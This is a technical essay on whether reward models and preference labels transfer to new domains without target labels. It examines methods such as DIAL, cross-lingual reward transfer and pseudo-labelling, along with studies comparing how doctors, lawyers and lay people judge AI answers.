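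However, a developer usually cannot tell from unlabelled data which assumption is right. Garg and colleagues prove this for a developer who knows that the shift is either covariate shift or label shift, but not which. Suppose half the patients in a source clinic have flu, and that 80% of patients with flu and 20% of the others have a fever. In the target clinic, 68% of patients have a fever. Under covariate shift, a patient with a fever still has an 80% chance of having flu. Under label shift, flu causes fever as often as before but has become more common. To produce that many fevers, it must now affect 80% of patients, so a patient with a fever has a 94% chance of having it. Both explanations fit the source records and the target's fever rate exactly.

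A doctor who knows there is an epidemic might choose the second explanation. That knowledge would be a good reason, but it comes from outside the data. Johansson and colleagues compare the problem to causal inference, where conclusions also depend on assumptions about things nobody has observed.

Some assumptions reduce the number of labels needed, but not to zero. The hospital might assume that doctors differ from crowd workers only in how much they value length on medical pairs. Crowd workers' labels cannot show how much doctors value length on these pairs, but labels from a few doctors can. If only the two worlds in the example are possible, the hospital could ask 20 doctors to judge one medical pair each, and conclude that it is in the first world if at least 13 choose the longer answer. This test would be wrong about 3% of the time in the first world and 2% in the second.

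### Guidelines, written norms and doctors' own answers

Another objection is that the two worlds would produce different records. Doctors who dislike long answers might write "in one line, please" in their questions. Their professional bodies might recommend brevity, and their own replies to colleagues would probably be short. All of these are evidence about what the doctors would choose, even though none is a label.

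This objection is correct, and such evidence can sometimes replace labels. Its weight should depend on how closely it tracks the doctors' choices. Suppose the hospital considers the two worlds equally likely, then finds a professional guideline that recommends brief answers. If such a guideline is three times as likely to exist in the second world as in the first, the probability of the second world rises from 50% to 75%.

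At exactly this point, the hospital should be indifferent, because both choices have an expected loss of 15 points of agreement. Picking the longer answer on medical pairs has a 75% chance of losing 20 points, and picking the shorter one has a 25% chance of losing 60. The guideline therefore justifies switching to shorter answers only if the guideline is more than three times as likely in the second world as in the first. Neither crowd workers' labels nor the guideline itself can establish that ratio. The hospital would need to know how well similar guidelines have predicted doctors' choices before.

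Clinical guidelines and professional norms might predict doctors' preferences badly. A guideline on seizures may say when a patient can drive again, but two answers can both follow it and differ in tone, length and detail. Professional norms describe what doctors ought to value, which may differ from what they do value. A developer who read only the norms would probably expect accuracy to matter most, yet MedArena's clinicians cited depth and detail more often than accuracy. Perhaps they cited accuracy less because both answers were usually accurate, but a developer could not have learned that from the norms either.

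The hospital might decide that its chatbot should follow the guideline even where its doctors would choose otherwise. The reward model would then have to predict which of two answers follows the guideline better, rather than which one the doctors would choose. People would still have to judge which answer that is, and they may disagree.

Answers written by doctors are more specific than guidelines because they show what doctors do with a particular question. But a doctor may write a short reply because another patient is waiting, and might prefer a longer answer written by someone else. A developer who treats each doctor's answer as preferable to a model's could therefore mistake brevity for a preference. Medical image models that learned to copy the length of reference answers show this risk.

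The doctors' questions could also be informative if the developer had labels from many other groups. If people who write terse questions usually prefer terse answers, the developer could learn this from lawyers, engineers and teachers and apply it to doctors. Garg and colleagues discuss similar methods that use several labelled domains to learn how a model's accuracy falls as inputs become less familiar, but they found that this relation can fail to hold in a new domain. Similarly, doctors might write tersely out of habit and still want detailed answers.

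### What a language model may already know

A language model's training data includes textbooks, journals and many arguments between doctors. If a developer asks it which of two answers a physician would choose, it may well predict the choice better than a reward model trained on crowd workers' labels. The developer could then use its predictions as substitute labels on the hospital's questions.

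The two-worlds argument does not rule this out. If doctors had different preferences, they would have written different things, and a language model trained on their writing would probably make different predictions. In pseudo-labelling, by contrast, a source-trained model labels the target inputs and then trains on those labels. If that model's only information about doctors comes from the crowd workers' choices, its labels would be the same in both worlds.

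But the hospital still has to find out whether the language model correctly predicts what its doctors prefer. Doctors who publish may want different things from doctors on a night shift. The model's developer has probably also trained it on preference data from people who are not doctors, which could bias its predictions towards those people's preferences. The model may also have learned a stereotype, such as that busy clinicians always want the shortest answer.

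The hospital could not learn which answers doctors prefer by asking the model how sure it is. One model might confidently predict that doctors will choose the longer answer and another that they will choose the shorter one, and the hospital would need some doctors' choices to know which model was right.

Checking predictions takes far fewer labels than training a reward model from scratch. With 400 comparisons, each on a different pair and judged by a randomly chosen doctor, the hospital could estimate the language model's match rate to within about five percentage points. It should not expect a rate near 100%, since doctors also disagree with one another. It should also check the pairs where the language model and the crowd workers disagree separately, because a good overall match rate could come entirely from easy pairs on which everyone agrees. Such a rate would show very little about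 whether the model can predict how doctors' judgments differ from crowd workers'.

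## What experiments on label-free transfer have tested

Researchers have tried label-free transfer on several kinds of new domain, and most report that it works. How useful these results are to the hospital depends on whose choices the researchers used to score the method. If doctors made those choices, a method that missed a difference between doctors and crowd workers would score lower. If the researchers copied the crowd workers' choices onto translated or reworded questions, the score would be the same whatever doctors prefer, so the hospital couldn't use it to learn whether doctors' preferences differ from crowd workers'.

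### DIAL and its four settings

Wu and Choudhury designed DIAL, a feature-alignment method for the hospital's situation. They start from Gemma-2b, a small language model, and add two output layers that read its internal features. The reward head scores answers, and the critic tries to tell the two domains apart. Training combines two losses:

- The source loss is the usual −log penalty on the source comparisons.
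- The domain loss is an estimate of the Wasserstein distance between source and target features, the least average movement that would turn one distribution into the other. The critic gives every answer a number and learns to make the source average exceed the target average by as much as possible, under a limit on how steeply its numbers can change. The language model then adjusts its features to shrink that difference.

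The table compares DIAL with a model trained only on source labels and with one trained on target labels. The first three rows give the average share of test pairs on which each model's preference matched the label. The last row gives the rank correlation between each model's scores and human scores.

| Source and target | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
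| Formal to ordinary Reddit posts | 67.1% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
| Ten safety examples to the full dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% | 99.9% |
| Fragments of essays to whole essays | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

DIAL closed the whole gap between the outer columns in the first row, about half of it in the second and third, and about a seventh in the fourth.

For the cross-lingual test, Wu and Choudhury took questions from three English-language Reddit forums, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and used a translation model to put them into Korean, Thai and Chinese. The paper describes no new judgments of the translations, so both the training and test sets apparently kept the labels of the English originals, with no preferences from Korean or Thai speakers. Someone who asks in Korean whether they may record a phone call probably wants to know Korean law, but the test still counts the answer preferred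 on the English-language forum as correct. Because the language changes and the labels do not, the shift is covariate by construction. DIAL recovered the accuracy lost in the change of language, which is useful, but the test did not require it to predict anyone's new judgments.

The second setting has the same limitation. A language model rewrote the source posts in formal English, apparently with their labels unchanged, and the target was the posts in their original wording. In the third setting, ten labelled examples and 130,000 unlabelled ones came from the same safety dataset. Neither the judgments nor the underlying mix of inputs differed, so DIAL only had to make up for the tiny labelled sample.

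Concept shift was possible in the fourth setting. The source data were parts of student essays, such as a thesis or a rebuttal, and the target data were whole essays. Human annotators had scored the two collections for separate competitions and may have valued different things in a paragraph than in an essay. Wu and Choudhury attribute the small gain to differences between the texts that make their features hard to align. A change in grading standards could also explain it, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. A simpler method that used no target data had a rank correlation of 0.562, slightly higher than DIAL's.

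Wu and Choudhury also tested the method on a shift that developers face during reinforcement learning, when a chatbot's answers drift away from those its reward model learned from. They trained a chatbot on 227 prompts that it should either answer or refuse, including harmless ones that look dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python process. After each round, they treated the chatbot's latest answers as an unlabelled target domain and adapted the reward model to them. The chatbot learned faster than it did with a fixed reward model. The experiment suits the method well because the rule for a correct response never changed, so the shift was a covariate shift.

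### What DIAL's theorem needs

Wu and Choudhury support DIAL with a bound on the reward model's error in the target:

target error ≤ source error + (K/2) · W

Here the error is the average probability that the reward model gives to the losing answer. W is the Wasserstein distance between the two domains, and K limits how fast the model's score can change from one answer to a nearby one. The two terms on the right correspond to DIAL's two losses.

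This bound, unlike the one with the joint-error term λ, has no term that requires target labels. Wu and Choudhury can omit it because they assume that a single true reward function determines which answer wins in both domains. If doctors and crowd workers would choose differently on the same pair, no such function exists and the theorem does not apply.

Even when the assumption holds, the proof has another problem. It defines the error in terms of a winning and a losing answer, but later replaces them with two answers in no particular order and compares all of the source's answers with all of the target's. When the order is random, the quantity in the proof averages exactly one half for every reward model, because its values for the two orders add up to one. A proof about errors has to compare the source's winning answers with the target's winning answers, and losing answers with losing ones.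 Unlabelled data do not show which answer won, and DIAL's training procedure pools the chosen and rejected answers.

The bound can fail even when alignment succeeds completely. Suppose that in each domain half the answers have features that earn a score of 2 and half have features that earn 0, and every pair contains one of each. The answer with a score of 2 always wins in the source, and the answer with 0 always wins in the target. Because the prompts differ, one true reward function could produce both patterns. The pools of features are identical, so W is zero and the bound puts the target error at no more than the source error, which is 12%. The target error is actually 88%. The distance would be above zero if the developer compared source winners with target winners and source losers with target losers, but that comparison requires target labels.

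In practice, alignment mostly paired preferred target answers with preferred source answers. When Wu and Choudhury plotted the features from the Korean legal-advice test, these two groups were close together. A multilingual model probably makes this easy, since an English answer and its Korean translation have similar features even before alignment. But if Korean readers had preferred the other answer in each pair, DIAL would have received the same data and learned the same features, so the preferred target answers would have been close to the rejected source answers.

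Wu and Choudhury describe a failure of this kind in an artificial task. The model must pick the odd one out of five foods, four from one category and one from another. A model trained on lists with four desserts may learn to pick whatever is not a dessert, which works on those lists but fails on lists with four vegetables. Across 20 combinations of source and target category, DIAL picked correctly 56% of the time, compared with 32% for training on the source alone and 20% for guessing.

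The failure arises when every source list has four fruits and a vegetable, and every target list has four vegetables and a fruit. The network could align the features of fruits and vegetables and still learn the rule "not a fruit", which is always right in the source and always wrong in the target. The correct rule, picking the odd one out, is the same in both domains, so the failure can happen without any change in judgment. Wu and Choudhury suggest using more varied target data, which would make the shortcut harder to learn but would not show whether people in the target wanted the odd one out.

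### Carrying a reward model into another language

Two years ago, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues trained a reward model on human ratings in one language and used it, without adaptation, to improve a language model that wrote in another. They tested document summarisation in six languages and open-ended dialogue in three. Self-reported native or advanced speakers then compared the language model's English and Spanish outputs from before and after the reward model was applied.

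For Spanish summaries selected by best-of-n, the judges preferred the improved output 67% of the time when the reward model was trained on English ratings and 69% when it was trained on Spanish ones. With reinforcement learning, the figures were 66% for the English reward model and 63% for the Spanish one. Wu, Balashankar and colleagues suggest that a model can more easily exploit a reward model's quirks, such as higher scores for certain words, when both were trained in the same language. In Spanish dialogue, the judges preferred the output improved with the English reward model only 52% of the time. With 100 comparisons, the margin of error is about ten points, so the English reward model may not have helped at all.

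These scores could have fallen if Spanish speakers had wanted something different, so they are better evidence than scores on a translated test set. But a win rate above 50% shows only that using the reward model was better than using none. Suppose the improved output wins 70% of the time on the three quarters of prompts where English and Spanish speakers judge alike, and 30% of the time on the quarter where their preferences are opposed. The overall win rate is still 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60%.

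In the same paper, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues tested agreement more directly by measuring how well each reward model predicted the human ratings of summaries in every language. In the five languages other than English, the English reward model was right 66.7% of the time on average, compared with 70.7% for models trained on each language's own ratings. Always predicting the more common rating would have been right 59.0% of the time. The English model was 8.8 percentage points behind in German, 0.5 behind in Vietnamese and slightly ahead in Russian. Different rating standards could explain some of the lost accuracy, but so could differences between the documents, which came from different collections and were in different languages.

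Summarising is a favourable case for transfer because a reader can check a summary against the document. The paper assumes that a good English answer is still good when translated, and calls this a weak assumption. A footnote adds that where culture matters more, "generations may be judged more differently across languages". The paper predicts less successful transfer in those cases but does not test this.

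Much of the later work tests transfer without using judgments from speakers of the target language. In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) machine-translated 86,000 comparisons from English datasets into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained one reward model per language and tested each on a translated English benchmark. The English reward models beat the target-language ones by an average of 2.6 to 6.0 points. Every version of the data had the same choices, so the experiment compares how well models learn from English and from translated text, and does not measure the preferences of Korean or Italian speakers.

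The averages also hide large differences between tasks. For one of the two base models, the English reward model was 26.7 points better than the Chinese one on reasoning, which includes code and mathematics, but 14 points worse on chat. One would expect a reward model to transfer best on reasoning, because the correct solution to an equation doesn't depend on who is asking. The hospital's questions about tone and detail are more like chat.

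More recent papers often use the same kind of check. *CroCo* (2026) tests its reward models and AI judges on a benchmark with prompts and answers translated into 23 languages. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) applies reward signals from an English-trained model to other languages and uses GPT-4o to judge 100 of the resulting pairs per language.

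Two papers from 2025 come closer to testing for concept shift. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) introduces a benchmark for ten cultures. Some of its questions come from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, and three annotators checked whether the preferred answers were culturally appropriate. A reward model that had learned only English speakers' values could lose points there as a result. *CARE* (2025) collects human rankings of answers to culture-specific questions, but its annotators were told to rely on a reference answer and to give less than 6 out of 10 to any answer containing wrong information. A reward model's errors on such data may therefore come from not knowing the facts about a culture rather than from not sharing its preferences.

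### Pseudo-labels and AI judges

Pseudo-labels add no information about target judgments if the model that produces them was trained only on source data. Karouzos and colleagues used a larger outside model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, as a teacher, so the pseudo-labels could in principle reflect information about the target from that model's training data.

The teacher wrote new answers to each target prompt, and its answer was always labelled as better than the human-written answer already in the dataset. Nobody compared the two before training. For both summaries and advice, the teacher was instructed to be "accurate, comprehensive, well-structured, and appropriately concise", so the labels favoured the same standard in both domains.

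Karouzos and colleagues combined these labels with five training objectives. DPO trains the language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. KTO uses single answers marked desirable or undesirable, and ORPO adds a preference term to ordinary imitation of the chosen answers. The other two are PPO and a similar algorithm, GRPO, which compares each answer's score with those of other answers to the same prompt. Besides the news-summary and cooking tests, the researchers tested transfer from safe answers about cybercrime to safe answers about violence.

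Pseudo-labels raised scores in all three domains. When Llama-3.1-8B learned only from Reddit data, its news summaries beat the human reference 35% to 59% of the time under DPO, KTO, ORPO and GRPO. With pseudo-labels for the news articles, the range was 78% to 83%. On cooking questions, the win rate with DPO rose from 61% to 76%. With GRPO, the share of answers about violence that passed a safety check rose from 40% to 96%. There were exceptions, including a second model that became much less safe when trained with DPO after imitating the teacher.

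A control experiment suggests that the gain came partly from the target texts, not only from having a stronger teacher. With DPO, pseudo-labels for news articles raised the win rate on news from 58% to 79%, whereas pseudo-labels for the Reddit posts raised it to 63%. A tenth of the pseudo-labels gave almost the same results as all of them.

The drawback of pseudo-labels was that summaries became less varied. Karouzos and colleagues had each model summarise the same article 16 times and measured how much the summaries differed in meaning, on a scale where identical summaries score 0. Pseudo-labels lowered the score from 0.24 to 0.07 under DPO, and from 0.35 to 0.25 under GRPO. Summaries of articles about food fads, a Greek island and football all began "The article discusses" and went on to say what "the author" argues or describes. This template appeared in about 10% of the pseudo-labelled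 model's summaries, close to the teacher's rate, and in about 0.2% of the human references.

GPT-5-nano judged the win rates for summaries and advice, and an automatic moderation tool from OpenAI scored safety. When Karouzos and colleagues checked a sample of the pseudo-labels with GPT-5-nano, it preferred the teacher's answer to the human one about 97% of the time. The pseudo-labels trained models to write like the teacher, and the models were then compared with human references by a judge that already favoured the teacher. High win rates were therefore likely whether or not readers of news summaries or members of a cooking forum would have agreed.

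Five volunteers checked the judge on the two advice forums, with three of them judging 60 pairs in each domain. Excluding ties, the judge agreed with individual volunteers 62% to 80% of the time, and the volunteers agreed with one another 69% of the time on engineering and 77% on cooking. This supports using the judge as a stand-in for general readers. But the volunteers weren't required to have any expertise, so the check could have missed a difference between general readers and experienced cooks.

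Karouzos and colleagues suspected such a difference because models trained on engineers' preferences answered cooking questions like engineers. One explained putting vegetables under a roasting turkey in terms of smoke, fat and fire risk. The researchers wrote a second prompt that told the judge to reward ordinary kitchen language and penalise technical jargon. With this prompt, models trained only on engineering data lost three to four points, while the pseudo-labelled DPO model gained 3.5. The researchers could now test for one particular change in preferences, but they had specified that change themselves.

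### Swapping one preference dataset for another

Le and colleagues trained each reward model on one of three helpfulness datasets or one of three harmlessness datasets, then tested it on the other two of the same kind without using any data from them in training. They used the datasets' existing labels, so the judgments in the training and test data could differ. Models trained on another dataset were on average 5.2 points less accurate than models trained on the test dataset's own labels.

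The loss was much larger for helpfulness than for harmlessness. Across two model families, the twelve transfers between helpfulness datasets lost 2 to 14 points, with an average of about 8. The overall average implies a loss of only about 2 points between harmlessness datasets. This may be because people agree more about what is harmful than about what is helpful, or because the harmlessness datasets contain more similar material.

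Le and colleagues mainly studied what happens when a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. They split the total loss into a part due to the weak labels and a part due to the change of dataset. Their method, ANCHOR, keeps a reward model's internal features close to those it had before training. It cut the loss due to weak labels from 1.15 points to 0.23. The loss due to the change of dataset is the 5.2 points, which remained even with the source's original labels.

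One of their comparisons suggests that some of this loss may come from learning the source's preferences too well. A Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels matched 79% of held-out labels in that dataset but only 58% in Anthropic's helpfulness data. Another version, trained on labels that a weak model chose using written principles, matched only 64% of the HelpSteer3 labels but 68% of Anthropic's.

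Either concept shift or covariate shift could explain this pattern. If the two groups of raters wanted different things, a model that fit one group more closely would fit the other worse. But HelpSteer3's answers are also about seven times as long, and a model that learned to compare long answers might do badly on short ones even if both groups had the same preferences. Because the labelling rules and the texts both change, this comparison can't show how much of the 5.2 points comes from each.

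### What the hospital could conclude

These results support label-free transfer when the judges stay the same. If the hospital had labels from its own doctors on carefully written questions, it could reasonably expect a method like DIAL to help with hurried, misspelt ones, or with answers from a newer chatbot. If it needed summaries in a second language, a reward model trained on the first would probably be better than none.

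The case for transfer from crowd workers to doctors is much weaker. In the tests where changed judgments could have lowered the score, transfer was usually incomplete. The English reward model predicted other languages' ratings less well, DIAL barely improved on essays, and Le and colleagues' models lost accuracy on other datasets. But the inputs also changed in all of these tests, so the results do not show whether judgments changed or by how much.

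More successes on translated or reworded data would not help show that a method predicts doctors' preferences, because it would do equally well on that data whatever doctors prefer.

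## Do experts and lay people judge the same answers differently? Medicine and law

To find out whether crowd workers can stand in for its doctors, the hospital needs a study in which both groups chose the better answer from the same pairs. The closest studies are small, and most asked the two groups different questions.

### Doctors and patients reading the same answers

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, had doctors and patients judge the same pairs of answers. They took 263 questions from a Chinese book for people with inflammatory bowel disease, a chronic illness of the gut, and paired each of the book's answers, most of them by specialists, with one from ChatGPT. Three specialist doctors and three patients read every pair without being told who had written which answer, chose the better one, and scored both from 1 to 5 on accuracy,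 completeness, empathy and overall quality.

The doctors rated the book's answers as more accurate than ChatGPT's, but the patients did the opposite. Both groups found ChatGPT's answers more complete, and neither group's ratings of overall quality differed significantly. Yan and colleagues suggest that the patients lacked the knowledge to check the facts. One of the specialists called ChatGPT's answers superficial and said they showed little understanding of how well drugs work or when to monitor them.

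The evidence for the doctors' half of this result is weak. Its p-value was 0.02, and the paper dismisses a difference in empathy with a p-value of 0.03 because it ran several tests. Correcting for the number of tests would probably make the doctors' result non-significant too, but not the patients', which had a p-value below 0.001. The doctors' initials also match those of three of the paper's authors, and the book grew out of work at a hospital where some of the authors are based. The ChatGPT answers date from 2023, so they don't show how accurate current models are.

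Yan and colleagues pool the choices of all six raters, who preferred ChatGPT 48.4% of the time. The raters were unanimous on only 29 of the 263 pairs. If they had chosen at random, they would have been unanimous on about eight. If each rater had an 84% chance of choosing the more popular answer in every pair, two raters would agree at the usual rate of 73%, and all six would be unanimous on about 92 pairs. The count could be low because individuals varied a great deal or because doctors and patients tended to choose different answers, and the pooled figures fit both explanations.

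Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, kept physicians' and lay people's ratings separate. They took 30 questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people ask doctors medical questions, and had three AI models answer each one. Five physicians and ten lay people rated all 90 answers from 1 to 5. The table shows some of the average ratings.

| Rated by | Quality | ChatGPT 5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
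|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | Medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians | Completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians | Potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Lay people | Clear steps to take | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Lay people | Ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Lay people | Trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |

These lay people's ratings for clear steps put the models in the same order as the physicians' ratings for accuracy, but their ratings for ease of understanding reversed it. A developer would therefore get opposite rankings depending on which of the two they asked about. Lay ratings for trust also followed the physicians' order, but the gap between first and last was only 0.15 points, compared with 0.54 for accuracy.

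Lay people and physicians rated different qualities of the answers, so Afolabi and colleagues correlate the two groups' average ratings across the 30 questions, separately for each model, instead of reporting an agreement rate. Lay people trusted Gemini's answers more when physicians rated them as more accurate (a correlation of 0.47), but trust and accuracy were almost unrelated for Claude (0.12) and ChatGPT (0.03). Lay people found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them as more accurate (−0.37) or more complete (−0.38). Lay trust also correlated with physicians' ratings of logical consistency for ChatGPT (0.50) and Gemini (0.45), but only weakly for Claude (0.11).

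The paper concludes that the two groups were generally aligned, but only eight of its 45 correlations are statistically significant, and about two would be expected to be significant by chance alone. With 30 answers per model, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.14 to 0.71 for Gemini's correlation of 0.47, and from −0.33 to 0.39 for ChatGPT's correlation of 0.03. These intervals overlap, so the correlations may not differ between the two models.

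Disagreement within each panel also limits how strongly the two panels' ratings could correlate. The reliability of a panel's average rating is the share of its variation that comes from real differences between answers rather than from which people rated them. It was 0.49 for the physicians and 0.50 for the lay people. Even if both panels had rated exactly the same quality, we would expect a correlation of only about √(0.49 × 0.50), or 0.49, so Gemini's 0.47 is about as high as it could be. The lay panel also needed twice as many people to reach the same reliability. The reliability of a single rater, estimated with a standard formula, is 0.16 for a physician and 0.09 for a lay person.

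### What lay people trust

These correlations are a weak test of whether lay people trust inaccurate medical answers, partly because the physicians thought most of the answers were fairly accurate. A stronger test would compare people's trust in two versions of the same answer, one of which contains a known error.

Patients' trust in a chatbot's replies can depend on the kind of question. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages*, a panel of patients rated replies from physicians and from a chatbot to messages from people with cancer. For messages asking for general education, about 22% of each source's trust ratings fell in the bottom two categories. For messages involving a medical decision, 49% of the chatbot's ratings fell in those categories, compared with 7% of the physicians'. The patients also found the chatbot's replies about decisions less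 complete, which they could perhaps judge without checking any facts.

Patients don't always prefer longer answers, either. In *Revolutionizing inflammatory bowel disease healthcare communication*, patients rated specialists' answers about treatment 4.54 out of 5 on average and ChatGPT's 4.21, and commented that the specialists were brief and focused. Their ratings showed no significant difference on basic facts or daily management. In *Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs* (2026), ten people rated simplified answers about diabetes. For ease of understanding, the five without a medical background gave an average of 4.78, and the five with a medical background gave 3.50. Their trust ratings were almost identical, at 4.02 and 4.00. The paper suggests that trained readers found the simplified answers uninformative, but with only 49 rated responses, one or two people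 could have produced the gap in ease of understanding.

Some of the apparent differences between experts and patients come from how researchers ask for ratings. *Between Knowledge and Care* (2026), another diabetes study, found that patients compared AI answers with having no information, while physicians compared them with good clinical care. The two groups did not rate the same answers, but even if they had, the physicians could have given every answer a lower score while ranking the answers exactly as the patients did. Asking people to choose between two answers avoids this problem. In *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), patients rated how comprehensible, trustworthy and reassuring the answers were, while medical professionals rated accuracy, style and precision. Because the groups rated different qualities, a difference in their scores would not show that they disagreed.

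### Doctors do not all choose alike

Doctors at different levels of seniority can prefer different answers. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025), eye doctors compared answers from AMIE, a medical AI system from Google, with answers from the case authors, without knowing which was which. Consultants, the most senior group, chose AMIE's answer in 36% of comparisons. Fellows chose it in 55%, and residents, who are still training, in 67%. If a hospital saved money by asking mainly residents, its consultants could disagree with the resulting reward model.

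On average, the doctors rated AMIE higher than the case authors on all five of the study's criteria. For example, they judged AMIE's proposed investigations appropriate 89% of the time, compared with 56% for the case authors. Yet they preferred AMIE's answer only 53% of the time, so they must have favoured the case authors' answers for something the five criteria did not cover.

In MedArena, clinicians compared answers to their own questions. They cited detail more often than accuracy as a reason for their preferences, but cited clarity less often than accuracy. Wu and colleagues emphasise that depth, detail and clarity were cited more often than accuracy, which is true of clarity only when it is added to detail. The evidence is thin, because clinicians gave a reason for only 153 of the 1,571 preferences and a language model sorted the reasons into categories.

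The reasons depended on the task. Clarity made up 60% of the reasons for choices about communicating with patients, and detail made up 75% for clinical documentation. A hospital that used its chatbot mostly for patient letters would therefore see different reasons from one that used it for medical records, even if their doctors had the same preferences. Some choices also took specialist knowledge that few crowd workers would have. For example, one clinician preferred an answer that correctly identified a neurofibrillary tangle, a sign of Alzheimer's disease, to one that described a structure not in the image.

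Wu and colleagues contrast MedArena with Chatbot Arena, a public site where mostly lay users compare models. The two sites' rankings could differ even if clinicians and lay people judged the same answers identically, because the mix of questions also affects the rankings. Suppose that everyone, clinician or not, prefers model A to model B on 70% of clinical questions and 40% of everyday ones. On a site with only clinical questions, A wins 70% of the time. On a public site where a tenth of the questions are clinical, A wins 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 40% = 43% of the time, so B ranks higher.

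Nor would similar rankings show that the groups agree, since a difference in questions can also hide a difference in judgment.

Agreement among physicians also does not show whether lay people would judge the same answers differently. OpenAI's HealthBench, for instance, grades answers to health questions against criteria that physicians wrote. Even if physicians agree with one another about whether an answer meets those criteria, lay people might not agree with them.

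### Legal advice and the people who read it

Lay people can prefer a model's legal advice to a lawyer's. In *Objection Overruled!* (2024), Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues collected answers to 18 questions about UK traffic, planning and property law from ChatGPT and from three lawyers. Each participant read nine of ChatGPT's answers and nine of the lawyers', and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each. Fifty people who were not told the source gave ChatGPT an average of 7.23 and the lawyers 6.74. In a repeat with 78 new people, the averages were 7.08 and 6.82. Another 50 people, who were told the source, rated the two about equally.

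The reason for the preference is unclear. ChatGPT's answers were shorter than the lawyers', averaging 124 words against 170, but scored as harder to read on a standard readability formula. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken complex language for quality. They also note that lawyers tend to hedge, whereas language models often sound overconfident. Someone asked how confident they would feel acting on each answer could favour the one that sounds more certain, even if they would choose the lawyer's answer when asked which was better.

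In one of the questions, a council had rejected somebody's plan for a coloured metal fence and told them to put up a basic timber one. The lawyer replied that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. ChatGPT advised complying with the council. If the lawyer is right, a client who took ChatGPT's advice might give up a fence they were entitled to build, but a lay reader could not tell from the two answers which to believe.

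The study did not check whether the advice was accurate, and no lawyers rated it. So the study shows that lay people would act on model-written advice, but not that lawyers would choose differently.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a newer dataset, records lawyers' own preferences but has no lay raters to compare them with. It contains 1,530 choices by practising lawyers on 30 tasks, such as revising an indemnity clause in a client's favour. For each task, a language model wrote answers at three intended levels of quality. Lawyers from the same pool also scored answers against rubrics, which are detailed criteria written by legal experts. The lawyers' choices matched the intended order much better than the rubric scores did (average rank correlation of 0.91 versus 0.15) and took less than half the time.

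This result is a reason to doubt that developers can replace lawyers' choices with a list of professional standards. The experts had written down what they thought a good answer needed, but their lists missed much of what lawyers noticed when they compared two answers. However, the intended quality levels came from giving one model different prompts, so the lawyers may have been responding partly to the resulting differences in style.

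Legal experts also disagree about how good an answer is. *LEXam* (2025) had three people with Swiss law degrees score 50 exam answers from 0 to 10. On average, their scores had a correlation of 0.70 and differed by about two points. Legal topics may still produce more agreement than everyday ones. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three annotators compare each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and they agreed 71.4% of the time overall. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.50 on law and regulation and 0.37 on daily life. The same pool of 16 people covered every topic, so these figures do not measure agreement between lawyers.

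### Knowledge, circumstances and standards

Most of the clearer differences seem to reflect differences in knowledge. A patient who rates a wrong answer as accurate does not want wrong answers, and the same is probably true of somebody who would act on bad advice about a fence. This is an inference, though, because neither Yan and colleagues nor Schneiders and colleagues corrected the lay raters' beliefs and asked them again.

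An experiment with AI judges suggests how much missing knowledge can matter. In *LegalRewardBench*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,331 pairs of answers to legal questions in Chinese and asked language models to pick the better answer in each, first without a reference answer and then with one. The reference answer raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 81% to 89% overall, and from 79% to 94% on tasks such as predicting a court's sentence. The effect was mixed on drafting legal documents, where GPT-5.2 improved from 77% to 83% but GPT-4o fell from 69% to 65% and Kimi-K2.5 from 72% to 67%. Knowing the facts seems to help more reliably in judging predictions than in judging how well a document is written.

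The experiment probably overstates how much reference answers help, because annotators had used those answers to write the rubrics behind the labels. The judges therefore received part of the marking scheme along with the missing facts. The judges were also language models, and lay people might not understand a reference answer or might ignore it.

Other differences come from people's circumstances. Patients know what it is like to live with a disease. In Yan and colleagues' study, experienced patients helped write the book's answers to 20 of the questions, mostly about emotional support. The book's answers to those questions scored significantly higher than ChatGPT's, although there was no significant difference across all the questions. The reasons given in MedArena also suggest that a doctor needs a different answer when writing for a patient than when writing a medical record.

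Lawyers may also be cautious partly because, as Schneiders and colleagues point out, they have to worry about their reputation, their licence and being sued for negligence. If lawyers prefer answers full of caveats because they are used to protecting themselves, a developer might not want a chatbot for clients to learn that preference. But a caveat can also warn the client about a real risk, and a lawyer's choice alone does not show whether the lawyer preferred the caveat for that reason or out of a habit of self-protection.

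Differences in standards, meaning those that would remain if both groups had the same facts, are the hardest to find in this evidence. The gap between consultants and residents could be one if senior doctors want a different kind of answer, but it could equally arise because consultants notice errors that residents miss. People with and without a medical background may have rated simplified text differently because their tastes differ, or because those with a medical background imagined themselves as the readers. If asked which answer would be better for a patient, the two groups might have agreed.

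### What a general reward model could carry over

Reward models trained on general preferences do better on legal answers than one might expect from Huang and colleagues' conclusion that such preferences "hardly transfer". The six models they tested that output a single score per answer chose the preferred legal answer 63% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Human annotators who independently judged a sample of the pairs agreed about 80% of the time, but the sample contained only about 67 pairs (5% of the total), so this figure is uncertain by roughly ten percentage points.

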